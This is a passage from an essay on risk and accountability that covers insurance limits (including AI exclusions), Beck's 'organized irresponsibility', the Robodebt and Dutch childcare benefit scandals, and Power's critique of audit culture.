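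A rejected applicant in the EU therefore has to rely mainly on the older law against discrimination. Under that law, once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts can be hard to get. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice to a German company for the same job and was rejected both times without an interview. She asked to see the file of whoever had got the job. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to learn even whether the company had hired anyone, though a court might take into account the company's refusal to tell her anything.

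## Insurance as a test of whether a risk can be managed

Liability law settles who pays after a harm, but an insurer has to decide beforehand whether to cover it, and loses its own money if it misjudges the danger. Beck thought this made insurers' judgments of risk unusually trustworthy. In essays of the 1990s he pointed out that engineers put the risk of a reactor accident close to zero, while private insurers refused to cover the full damage. He took that refusal to mark the border of the risk society, which separates dangers that institutions can calculate and pay for from those that companies and governments go on producing though nobody has arranged to pay for them.

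The idea is attractive because it adds a rough measure to a theory that Beck never tested, and anyone can use it by asking an insurer for a quote. The actuary Michael Fackler similarly suggests that the availability of insurance is a good indicator of whether a risk is known.

### How insurance works

The historian Uwe Lübken, in Culver and colleagues, traces the insurance industry back to a contract between Genoese sea traders in the fourteenth century. The principle has changed little. Many shipowners each pay a small sum into a pool, which pays for the few ships that are lost. The insurer bases the price on past losses and adds something for expenses and reserves. A deductible leaves the owner with the first part of any loss, which gives him a reason to be careful, and an exclusion leaves out dangers that the insurer does not want to cover.

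Insurance also changed what people argued about after an accident. Beck told Culver and colleagues that people once assumed a worker who hurt his arm in a factory must have made a mistake and was responsible for the injury. He described insurance as a technical way of handling such conflicts. In France, for example, an 1898 law required employers to compensate injured workers whoever was at fault, and employers bought insurance to cover the cost. The worker no longer had to prove negligence, which was a great gain. But the employer no longer had to explain himself either, since an insurer can pay for a harm in full without anyone explaining how it happened.

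### A thousand policies

Suppose that an insurer sells policies to 1,000 employers who use hiring software, and that each employer has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the employers' troubles have nothing to do with one another, the total will usually stay fairly close to that. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far results stray from the average, is

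√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

and losses will exceed $20 million in fewer than two years in a thousand.

Now suppose that all 1,000 employers rent the same program, and that the 1% is the chance of a fault that produces a claim against all of them. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the remaining year. The standard deviation is now about $99 million.

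This makes the cover much more expensive, because the insurer has to keep money ready for the bad year and its investors want a return on that money. Suppose the insurer keeps enough for $20 million of losses in the first case and $1 billion in the second, and investors want 5% a year on the part that premiums do not cover. Ignoring expenses, the insurer breaks even at about $10,500 a policy in the first case and $57,000 in the second.

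An insurer can normally make its results steadier by selling more policies. Having 4,000 policies lowers the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 16% if the policies are unconnected, but if they are all on the same program, the bad year costs $4 billion.

A shared fault also makes the risk harder to estimate. After ten years, the first insurer has seen about 100 claims and can estimate the true rate to within about 10%. The second has a 90% chance of having seen no claims, in which case it cannot tell whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Correlated losses therefore tend to leave probabilities unknown as well, though textbooks list the two as separate obstacles to insurance.

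The remaining obstacle is damage without an obvious upper end. The example avoids it by stopping every claim at $1 million, and real insurers write such limits into their policies for the same reason. A limit protects the insurer but does not reduce the damage. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, examine who pays the rest after nuclear and other industrial catastrophes. In the OECD countries, they find, governments regularly take on the top layer, openly or by implication, and they call this a subsidy to the industries that create the risk. The United States has capped the liability of its nuclear operators by law since 1957. (Beck's non-compensability is a stronger idea, since an insurer can go bankrupt over damage that money would repair perfectly well.)

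### From compensation to precaution

François Ewald, whose work on precaution Beck borrowed, had written a history of French social insurance. In his account, people in the nineteenth century were supposed to foresee their own misfortunes and bear them, while in the twentieth, society shared the cost of accidents through insurance. *The return of Descartes's malicious demon* (Ewald, 2002) describes a further change under way by the end of that century, as uncertainty reappeared in the light of newer science. Governments, which had consulted scientists to learn how large a risk was, now consulted them more for the doubts they raised.

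The demon comes from Descartes, who imagined a powerful deceiver to find out which of his beliefs he could doubt. Ewald asked decision-makers to do the same before they act. They have to consider what they do not know and what they only suspect, and "imagine the worst possible", as Beck quotes him.

This changes what officials have to answer for. Under compensation, a minister who followed the accepted safety rules had usually done enough, and the insurance fund paid the victims. Under precaution, people can blame him for failing to act when safety was in doubt. In 1999 a special court tried three former French ministers over delays in screening donated blood for HIV in 1985. It convicted one but imposed no penalty.

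Precaution is impossible to follow strictly. Beck summed it up as the view that nothing is safe until someone has proved it harmless, and nobody can prove that of anything. Doing without a new medicine might also lead to disaster. Someone therefore has to choose which doubts count, which is again a question of the relations of definition. A government also has reason to replace compensation with precaution only if compensation has failed, and Beck's critics dispute that it has.

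### What insurers did after September 2001

Until September 2001, American insurers routinely included terrorism in their commercial policies at no charge. Terrorism was therefore a manageable risk by Beck's test. The September 11 attacks led to claims of around $40 billion, and fifteen days after the attacks the industry told Congress that offering such cover would become impossible.

Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied how insurers responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concluded that their findings challenged many of Beck's claims about catastrophe and insurability. Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, followed the argument through six years of Congressional hearings. His strongest evidence is the testimony of the director of aviation at New Orleans airport. The airport had been paying $321,000 a year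 for up to $300 million of cover, including war and terrorism. After 20 September, it could get only a policy that excluded both. Soon afterwards, one insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and then another offered the same amount for just over $300,000. By late October, before the government had promised insurers any money, the airport had an offer of a further $100 million for $573,000.

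In a written statement to a committee hearing, an insurance representative called terrorism "not quantifiable and therefore not insurable". In his spoken testimony, he said that it was not quantifiable "at this stage". Bougen could not tell whether this was tactics or ignorance.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, changed course almost as quickly. In October 2001, as Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005) recount, it asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism. By 2004 it had sorted the country into three price bands. Insuring a $10 million building with $5 million of contents against terrorism cost $300 a year in most places, $6,200 in cities such as Boston and Seattle, and $50,000 in New York and three other cities.

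Congress had meanwhile passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which promised insurers federal money after another attack. Congress meant the law to last three years, while the industry learned to price the risk, but has renewed it repeatedly. Bougen attributes the original law more to lobbying by insurers and property owners than to any real inability to insure against terrorism. In 2005 the US Treasury warned that federal support was likely to hold back the private market, and the Congressional Budget Office found that it weakened the incentive to make buildings safer.

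Insurers have other ways of passing on large losses. An earlier paper by Bougen, *Catastrophe risk*, examines how they use reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and investors in the capital markets. For example, an investor who buys a catastrophe bond earns high interest but loses the money invested if a specified disaster happens. This spreads a shared loss over people who can bear it, though it doesn't make the loss smaller. In the worked example, a billion-dollar loss would ruin a small insurer, but pension funds around the world could absorb it without much trouble.

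### Where the border runs

The critics show that a refusal to insure is poor evidence that a danger is beyond control. Insurers may refuse because a recent event has frightened them, or because they hope the government will pay. An offer of cover is also poor evidence that a danger is under control. Before 2001, insurers provided terrorism cover for free because they had hardly considered the risk.

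The critics' evidence is limited, however, because most of the policies that insurers sold after the attacks excluded nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought it highly unlikely that the market would expand such cover by itself. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the federal programme, quoted a reinsurer's chief executive who said that the industry did itself no good by claiming it could not price terrorism, but he made an exception for the same weapons and for radiological ones. A year after the attacks, the secretary general of the Geneva Association, the insurers' own think tank, argued that society has to bear the ultimate uninsurable risk, according to i-law.

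Beck answered his critics in a chapter of his 2007 book, published in German. He had already given some ground in a 2002 essay, quoted by Bougen, where he wrote that private insurers would not disappear and that the new conflict would be over how businesses, insurers and states divided the costs. But in the 2007 book he still wrote of threats against which nobody can "adequately" insure. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he calls the new dangers "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects" and gives the example of a global recession, for which no insurance company could compensate everyone.

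With these qualifications, the claim is hard to fault, but it is no longer a simple test of whether a risk can be managed. A policy can cover part of a risk and leave out the rest through its exclusions and upper limit, so the existence of cover shows little. It is more useful to ask who pays for what the policy leaves out. For terrorism and nuclear accidents, it is largely taxpayers, who took no part in pricing the risk. Ericson and Doyle add that insurers' decisions about uncertainty create shortages of cover and new forms of exclusion, so insurance can create uncertainty as well as protect people from it.

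### Writing AI into policies, and out of them

Most business insurance policies were written without AI in mind and neither include nor exclude it. An insurer may therefore have to pay for an AI failure whose risk it never priced, much as insurers did for terrorism in 2001. The industry calls this silent cover, and some insurers have begun to end it.

ISO, now part of the data company Verisk, drew up optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). American insurers could attach them to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged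 use of AI. Insurers can still cover AI, since each chooses whether to use the wording. A rejected job applicant's discrimination claim would usually fall under a separate employment policy, to which the ISO exclusions do not apply.

Insurers' stated worry resembles the second half of the worked example. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The worry is reasonable because many businesses build their products on models from the same few developers.

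Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay when a system performs much worse than it did at the outset, for instance when a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy requires somebody to measure the system first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has published a standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it, and ties insurance to the results.

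So far this fits the critics' account of ordinary failures and Beck's account of shared ones. But it is early, and an exclusion written in 2026 may prove as temporary as the one New Orleans airport received in September 2001. Beck's narrower claim would gain support if insurers learned to price individual failures but kept excluding those that hit thousands of customers at once, and if governments then covered the excluded losses.

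### The insurer as inspector

Insurers have inspected dangerous machines before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Fire insurers helped set up Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment. An insurer has a stronger reason to be careful than an inspector who earns a fee whatever he finds, because the insurer pays if a boiler it approved fails. It can also demand information, refuse cover, or raise the price until the owner makes repairs.

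These powers satisfy most of the conditions for accountability. The company has to disclose what it does, the insurer can question it, and the company faces consequences. But the forum is the insurer, which asks about its own losses. If a policy on a hiring tool pays at most $5 million, the insurer has little financial reason to prevent losses above that amount. It has even less reason to look for discrimination that rejected applicants will never be able to prove, because a harm that produces no claim costs it nothing. The applicants cannot question the insurer's findings and normally will not see them.

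Boilers also suited this kind of inspection unusually well because they exploded one at a time, and inspectors could use what they learned from each explosion on the next boiler. An insurer of 1,000 employers that use the same hiring program may first learn of a fault when it affects all of them at once.

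## How responsibility disappears in a chain of decisions

When a fault in a shared hiring program turns away thousands of applicants, the employers can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the settings the employers chose, and the insurer can say it paid what the policies covered. They may all be right. Beck called this organized irresponsibility, in which each organization has its own remit, yet nobody can hold any of them to account for the joint result. The phrase is the subtitle of his 1988 book *Gegengifte* ("antidotes"), published in English in 1995 as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*.

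### Mills and the office

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills used the phrase "organized irresponsibility" before Beck did, in *White Collar* (1951), to describe life among the salaried middle classes. As companies grew, they split each decision among departments, until every manager seemed to be a middle manager and paperwork separated the people who made decisions from the people who carried them out. Mills borrowed the critic Edmund Wilson's description of American capitalism as "a vast system for passing the buck". He also quoted a passage from Kafka in which nobody will ever learn which clerk decided a case or on what grounds, and hardly anyone would still care if they could.

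Mills was mainly interested in power. A farmhand with a cruel landlord knew whom to fear and whom to rebel against, but an office worker in a large corporation could not find the person responsible for her situation. Mills thought that even decent managers who were not greedy themselves could run an organization that behaved greedily, because "irresponsibility is organized into it".

Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, traces Beck's concept of organised irresponsibility back to Mills. She also distinguishes two senses of responsibility: attributability, which means that others can trace an outcome to somebody who caused it, and having to answer for that outcome. Mills's office worker had trouble with both, but she knew which company she worked for. Beck extended the idea to harms that pass through companies, ministries, laboratories and courts, where even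 the responsible organization is hard to identify.

### Beck's quarrel with Luhmann

Beck developed his version in an argument with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose *Ökologische Kommunikation* came out in 1986, the same year as *Risikogesellschaft*. Luhmann argued that modern society consists of separate systems, each of which can handle a problem only in its own terms. As Beck summarizes him, the economy deals in prices, politics in majorities, law in guilt and science in truth. A dying forest doesn't fit any of these terms, and nobody is in charge of it. A sawmill owner notices when timber becomes more expensive, and a minister notices when voters become angry.

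Beck agreed with most of this but drew the opposite conclusion. By his account, Luhmann saw protesters and counter-experts as the real danger because their noise disturbs systems that otherwise run smoothly. Beck mocked this as the doctrine that "silence decontaminates". He thought the danger lay in the division between systems, because the problems that fall between them are the ones modern societies most urgently need to solve.

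This was hard on Luhmann, who never denied that fish die in polluted rivers. He argued that dead fish have no effect on society until people communicate about them, and Beck had a similar view of how risks become public. They differed more over whether anything could be done. Luhmann doubted that anyone could steer a society made of such systems, while Beck thought that people had made the rules for assigning responsibility and could change them.

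Beck described the result as a coexistence of *Zuständigkeit* and *Unzurechenbarkeit*. The English translation uses "responsibility" and "impunity", but the German terms are drier. *Zuständigkeit* means that a matter falls within an office's remit, and *Unzurechenbarkeit* means that nobody can attribute the outcome to that office. Beck's argument doesn't require anyone to have planned this, although his image of a labyrinth with a construction plan makes the impunity sound deliberate. The division of labour that lets specialists do their own jobs well can also leave nobody answerable for the whole.

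### The steps, one by one

Beck's argument can be set out in four steps. (The numbering is not his.)

1. Organizations divide a task. One designs a product, another supplies the data, another approves it and another uses it.
2. Each follows its own rule, and can show that it did.
3. The harm comes from the combination, so an inspector who looks at any one part may find nothing wrong.
4. Courts look for a single author. They ask who caused the damage, and each party truthfully replies that its own part would not have been enough.

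Beck's example was a lead crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Penny-sized flecks of lead and arsenic fell on the town, leaves turned brown, and residents suffered from rashes and headaches. White dust visibly poured from the factory's chimneys. Yet at the trial the judge offered to drop the charges for a payment of 10,000 marks, because three other glassworks in the area gave off the same pollutants. Beck concluded that each polluter is held less responsible as the number of polluters grows.

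The first three steps are hard to avoid in any large undertaking, but the last is a choice. The Japanese judges in the Yokkaichi case chose joint liability instead. So whether responsibility disappears depends a good deal on the rule judges apply when they cannot separate the contributions.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money, under a scheme that journalists named Robodebt.

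People on Australian benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on it. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over the year. Since the early 2000s, the welfare agency had compared the two sets of figures and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious by hand.

In 2015 the Department of Human Services began to replace this work with an online system, which was fully running by September 2016. People whose figures did not match received a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the system spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. The department could send 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the cases its staff had previously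 investigated in a year.

Suppose that someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income while she is on benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight when divided by 26. The program therefore treats her as having concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she claimed. To keep the sum simple, suppose that the full benefit is A$550 and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. Her supposed entitlement is then

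550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 a fortnight

and the department bills her for the other A$450, thirteen times over, or A$5,850. She owes nothing.

The errors do not cancel out. The average is too low for the months when she was working, but she received no benefits in those months, so there is nothing to adjust. The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits typically do not.

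Both figures in the calculation were correct. She had earned A$26,000 over the year and nothing while claiming. The tax office had no reason to record her earnings by fortnight, because income tax is annual. The false debt appeared only when another department combined the figures, as one would expect from Beck's third step.

Mortgage Business reports in *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some went without food to pay, and some who received notices took their own lives.

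### Who knew, and what they did about it

The Department of Human Services ran the program, but the Department of Social Services was in charge of the law the program was supposed to apply. Private debt collectors pursued the money, a tribunal heard individual appeals, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman dealt with complaints about how the program was run.

Warnings reached most of those involved. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that income averaging did not fit the law, which required income to be assessed each fortnight. Ministers still approved the Robodebt scheme in 2015, believing it needed no new legislation. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that once notices went out, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging. But the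 tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions, and they were binding only in the individual case. The department could cancel one person's debt without appealing and keep billing everyone else.

In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. Officials left it as a draft, so the department never had a final opinion it would have to act on.

Some of the checks helped the scheme to survive. In April 2017 the Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and more help for people looking for evidence, but did not rule on whether averaging was legal. Supporters of the scheme could then cite his report in its defence. The Department of Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC for close to A$1 million to review the scheme, but received a slide presentation instead of a final report. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme severely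 criticised the watchdogs as well as the departments. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post, highlights its comments on the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

Two women who had received notices challenged their debts in court. When Madeleine Masterton took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. Deanna Amato's debt disappeared too, but her lawyers continued her case. In November 2019 the government conceded in that case that it had no lawful basis for a debt that rested on averaging alone.

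A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It held 46 days of hearings, heard 115 witnesses and received more than 1,000 submissions (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. In a sealed chapter she referred several people to other authorities, including the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

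Managers and ministers caused the error, although the scheme's nickname suggests that the software did. The averages could be worked out on a pocket calculator, and welfare staff had sometimes used them before 2015. If the department had run the same program but demanded payslips before raising a debt, it would have sent many annoying letters but few false bills. If it had kept its staff and told them to rely on averages, it would have made the same error much more slowly. Automation made it possible to repeat the error 20,000 times a week. It also removed the official who might have telephoned an employer and noticed that the claimant had been telling the truth.

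Beck's four steps explain why the scheme lasted, but they do not fully explain how it began, because not everyone was following the rules. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. This was ordinary deception, but the division of labour made it easier, since the people who knew the law had to rely on another department's description of what the program would do.

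### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents who pay for childcare can claim much of the cost from the tax authority. They receive the money in advance and have to prove afterwards that they were entitled to it. Between about 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error and demanded that they repay everything, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

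The severity came from the law and from how officials and judges read it. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €9,000 and the parent pays €1,000. If the parent had proof for only €900 of her share, the authority treated her as having had no entitlement and reclaimed the whole €9,000 rather than a proportionate part. A missing signature or a late payment could have the same result. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her an ordinary repayment plan.

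Software helped to decide whom officials would examine. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model that had been trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair, *Xenophobic Machines*, describes how officials received no explanation of a high score, so they knew only that the parent was supposed to be suspicious. (The model was separate from SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.)

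Officials also chose targets without the model. In 2013, after television reports that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a harder line, and the authority set up a team to look for organized fraud. In 2014 the team stopped the payments of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

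The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years trying to obtain the files. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo telling her superiors that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also recommended compensation. Members of parliament learned of Palmen's memo only in 2020.

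When parents appealed, the judges agreed with the authority's reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Only in October 2019 did it allow the authority to take into account what parents had actually paid. In its own review two years later, the court accepted that it had applied the strict rule for too long.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also the parliament that had passed the law without a proper provision for hardship and the judges who had upheld it. For years each had been able to blame another. Officials said the law left them no choice, and they could cite the judges. The judges thought they were applying the law as parliament had enacted it, while members of parliament who had demanded toughness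 on fraud left individual cases to the officials and the courts.

The Dutch case fits Beck's account better than Robodebt does, because so much of the damage came from people who were doing what their institution expected. The blame also divides differently between law and software. If the authority had chosen whom to examine by lottery, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families over small gaps in their paperwork, but the lottery would not have singled out foreigners. Much of the blame for who came under suspicion therefore lies with the model and the officials who designed it, while the law and the courts made suspicion so expensive for families. Nobody knows exactly how many of the victims the model flagged, and the Eindhoven families came under suspicion without it.

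### Many hands, and machines that learn

Discussions of such cases often draw on two other ideas, both different from Beck's. The first is the problem of many hands, which the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that outsiders find it hard to say who was responsible for it, even in principle. Thompson argued that each official was still answerable for what they had done or failed to prevent.

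The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, when he wrote about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He argued that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted or controlled what such a machine would do, it seems unfair to blame either of them for it.

The differences matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Suppose a hiring tool rejects older applicants. If fifteen engineers at one company each changed a few lines of its code, that is a problem of many hands, and good records would help to establish who did what. If a single engineer built the tool and it picked up a pattern she could not have foreseen, there may be a responsibility gap, and perfect records would show only that she was not at fault. Beck had a third situation in mind, in which the vendor met its technical standard, the employer followed the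 instructions, and an auditor tested everything in the contract, which did not mention age. The outcome was foreseeable and the records are complete, but they show that everybody did their assigned job. More evidence will not identify a culprit until somebody changes the assignments.

In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, a discussion paper from a French business school, Heilbrunn (2026) follows a job application through data scientists, software suppliers, recruiters, managers and compliance officers. He observes that each can explain their own contribution, but nobody can account for the decision. His main claim is that organizations are getting better at reconstructing their decisions and worse at producing anyone who will answer for them. He supports this with invented cases and philosophy, and does not measure either trend. Robodebt counts against part of his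 claim, since Holmes could establish who had known what largely because emails and drafts had survived. But she also needed the power to summon people and question them about those documents.

Responsibility gaps played little part in either scandal. The Robodebt program did not learn from data, and anyone who understood averages could have predicted what it would do to a seasonal worker. The Dutch model did learn from data, but somebody had decided that it could use citizenship and that officials would not see the reasons for its scores. Managers could have foreseen trouble from both decisions without knowing any particular parent's score. Gaps may become more important as people hand longer tasks to AI systems, so when an organization says that nobody could have known, it is worth checking whether somebody in it had already written a memo warning of the problem.

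### How late, and with what consequences

A critic of Beck could reply that responsibility did not disappear in either country. Inquiries named officials and ministers, courts struck down the practices, and the victims received money. If irresponsibility were organized, as Beck argued, none of this should have happened.

The reply is correct about the outcome, and it rules out the strongest version of Beck's claim. But the dates are discouraging.

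| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| An internal lawyer warns | 2014 | 2017 |
| The ombudsman reports | April 2017 | August 2017 |
| The practice loses its legal basis in court | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| A public inquiry assigns blame | July 2023 | December 2020 |

In Australia, almost five years passed between the legal advice and the government's concession in court. Holmes made her referrals in July 2023, but the anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate and did not begin until April 2025 (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). The commission reported in March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet submission.

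The delay was expensive. In 2015 the Australian government expected the Robodebt scheme to bring in A$1.5 billion. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million to collect A$785 million, which it then had to give back. A settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 refunded or cancelled the debts and added A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened the settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence the victims had lacked. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions* (2026), which puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. Parliament then had to pass a law to stop the welfare system from counting the compensation as income (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

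The Dutch government first set aside €500 million for compensation, but later estimates of the cost exceeded €9 billion. Parents recognized as victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025, about 70,000 people had applied, and the authorities had recognized more than 40,000 of them. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents in care, though its figures do not show how many would have stayed at home otherwise.

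Taxpayers paid nearly all of this. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for using nationality unlawfully, but the fine moved money from one part of the state to another. The people who had made the decisions lost much less. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but his party came first in the election two months later and he remained prime minister. Dutch prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state is immune from prosecution.

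In Australia, a public service inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had already left, including two former heads of the department, and the penalties for the others went no further than demotion. The anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it, Withnell and Serena Wilson of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Neither will face trial on that evidence. *'Grossly disappointing'*, published by Michael West Media, quotes the commission's explanation that "key admissions and statements" from its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings. Commissions of this kind can force witnesses to answer, but in return the law limits the use of those answers against them, which can make it harder to punish the people found responsible.

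The NACC cleared Morrison of corruption and attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison took this as a rejection of Holmes's findings about him. The Greens, in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free* (2026), complained that no minister had been held to account. Both are interested parties, but they describe the same arrangement, in which the minister was in charge of the proposal and depended on his officials to tell him whether it was legal. After two long inquiries, Australians still disagree about whether he should have asked more questions.

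Blaming individuals can also let those who made political decisions escape responsibility, as Galantino illustrates with the earthquake that struck L'Aquila, in central Italy, in 2009. A court convicted seven members of an official risk commission, most of them experts, of manslaughter for giving vague and ineffective assessments before the earthquake. Higher courts later acquitted six of them, and the seventh received a two-year sentence. Nobody held local politicians responsible, in court or in public debate, for failing to strengthen buildings or prepare the population.

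A weaker version of Beck's claim holds. Dividing a decision makes it slow and expensive, though not impossible, to find out who was responsible, and by default nobody tries. Masterton and Amato needed free legal help, the Dutch parents needed a stubborn lawyer, and both countries needed journalists and opposition politicians who kept pursuing the matter. An organization that expects its victims to have no such help can reasonably expect never to be held accountable.

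## Why institutions answer risk with more checking

Governments often respond to a failed check by adding another one. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch data protection authority gained a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. Both may be good ideas, but an ombudsman, a tribunal and a firm of consultants had already looked at parts of Robodebt. An auditor who tested only whether the program calculated averages correctly would have passed it.

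Beck explained why people who feel endangered demand protection, but he said less about why institutions so often provide it through audits. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has studied that question since the early 1990s.

### The audit explosion

In 1994 Power published *The Audit Explosion*, a pamphlet for the think tank Demos. He had noticed that people in Britain were using the word "audit" for more and more activities. Companies had long had financial audits, but now there were also medical, environmental and value-for-money audits, among others. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), a book first published in 1997, develops the argument. It attributes the growth to political demands for accountability and control, and warns that people expected more from audits than auditors could deliver.

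Much of the demand came from changes in British government. From the 1980s, ministers handed services to agencies, hospital trusts and private contractors, and gave them budgets and targets, an approach political scientists call new public management. Ministers no longer ran the hospitals but still had to show voters that their money was well spent, and auditors' reports let them do so without taking back control.

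Reformers borrowed the model from company accounts. Shareholders cannot watch the managers who spend their money, so they rely on an outside accountant to check what the managers report. The model assumes distrust, which is reasonable when strangers' savings are at stake. Power worried more about what happened when the model reached doctors, teachers and academics, who had previously done much of the judging of one another's work. In a 1994 essay that Maltby (2007) analyses in *There is no such thing as audit society*, he wrote that the audit society "trusts auditors before operatives".

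### Checking the system instead of the work

Auditors rarely look at everything an organization does, because it would take too long. Suppose that a company pays a million invoices a year and an auditor needs two minutes to check each one. That comes to about 33,000 hours, or 19 years' work for one person. So she looks at how the company controls its payments. If two managers have to sign each one, she draws 60 payments at random and looks for both signatures. If 5% of all payments lacked a signature, the chance of drawing 60 good ones in a row would be

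0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

So if all 60 are in order, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the payments lack a signature.

She has saved 19 years of checking but has learned only about signatures. Nearly 50,000 payments might still lack a signature, and two managers can both sign a false invoice. Power called this kind of work "the control of control".

The approach spread well beyond accounting. Under quality standards, manufacturers are certified for having written procedures and following them, so a company could be certified for making a useless product as long as it made every one the same way. University auditors spent more time examining how departments collected and answered students' complaints than sitting in lectures.

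An organization can pass this sort of check only if it has kept records, so it appoints people to write procedures and trains staff to record what they do. An auditor counts a patient as having been turned to prevent bedsores only if a nurse has initialed the chart, and counts an initialed entry even if the nurse forgot to turn the patient. Power calls this preparation making organizations auditable. It goes on all year, whether or not an auditor ever visits, and Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that it drives the audit society.

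### Decoupling and colonization

Power described two ways audits typically go wrong. One is decoupling, in which the organization gives the auditors a compliance office, files and a well-briefed manager to deal with, while everyone else works as before. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organizations adopt formal structures to look legitimate and then keep them separate from the real work. For example, when British councils introduced managerial audits into their children's homes in the 1990s, residential staff kept much of their autonomy and sometimes went through the audit as a ritual.

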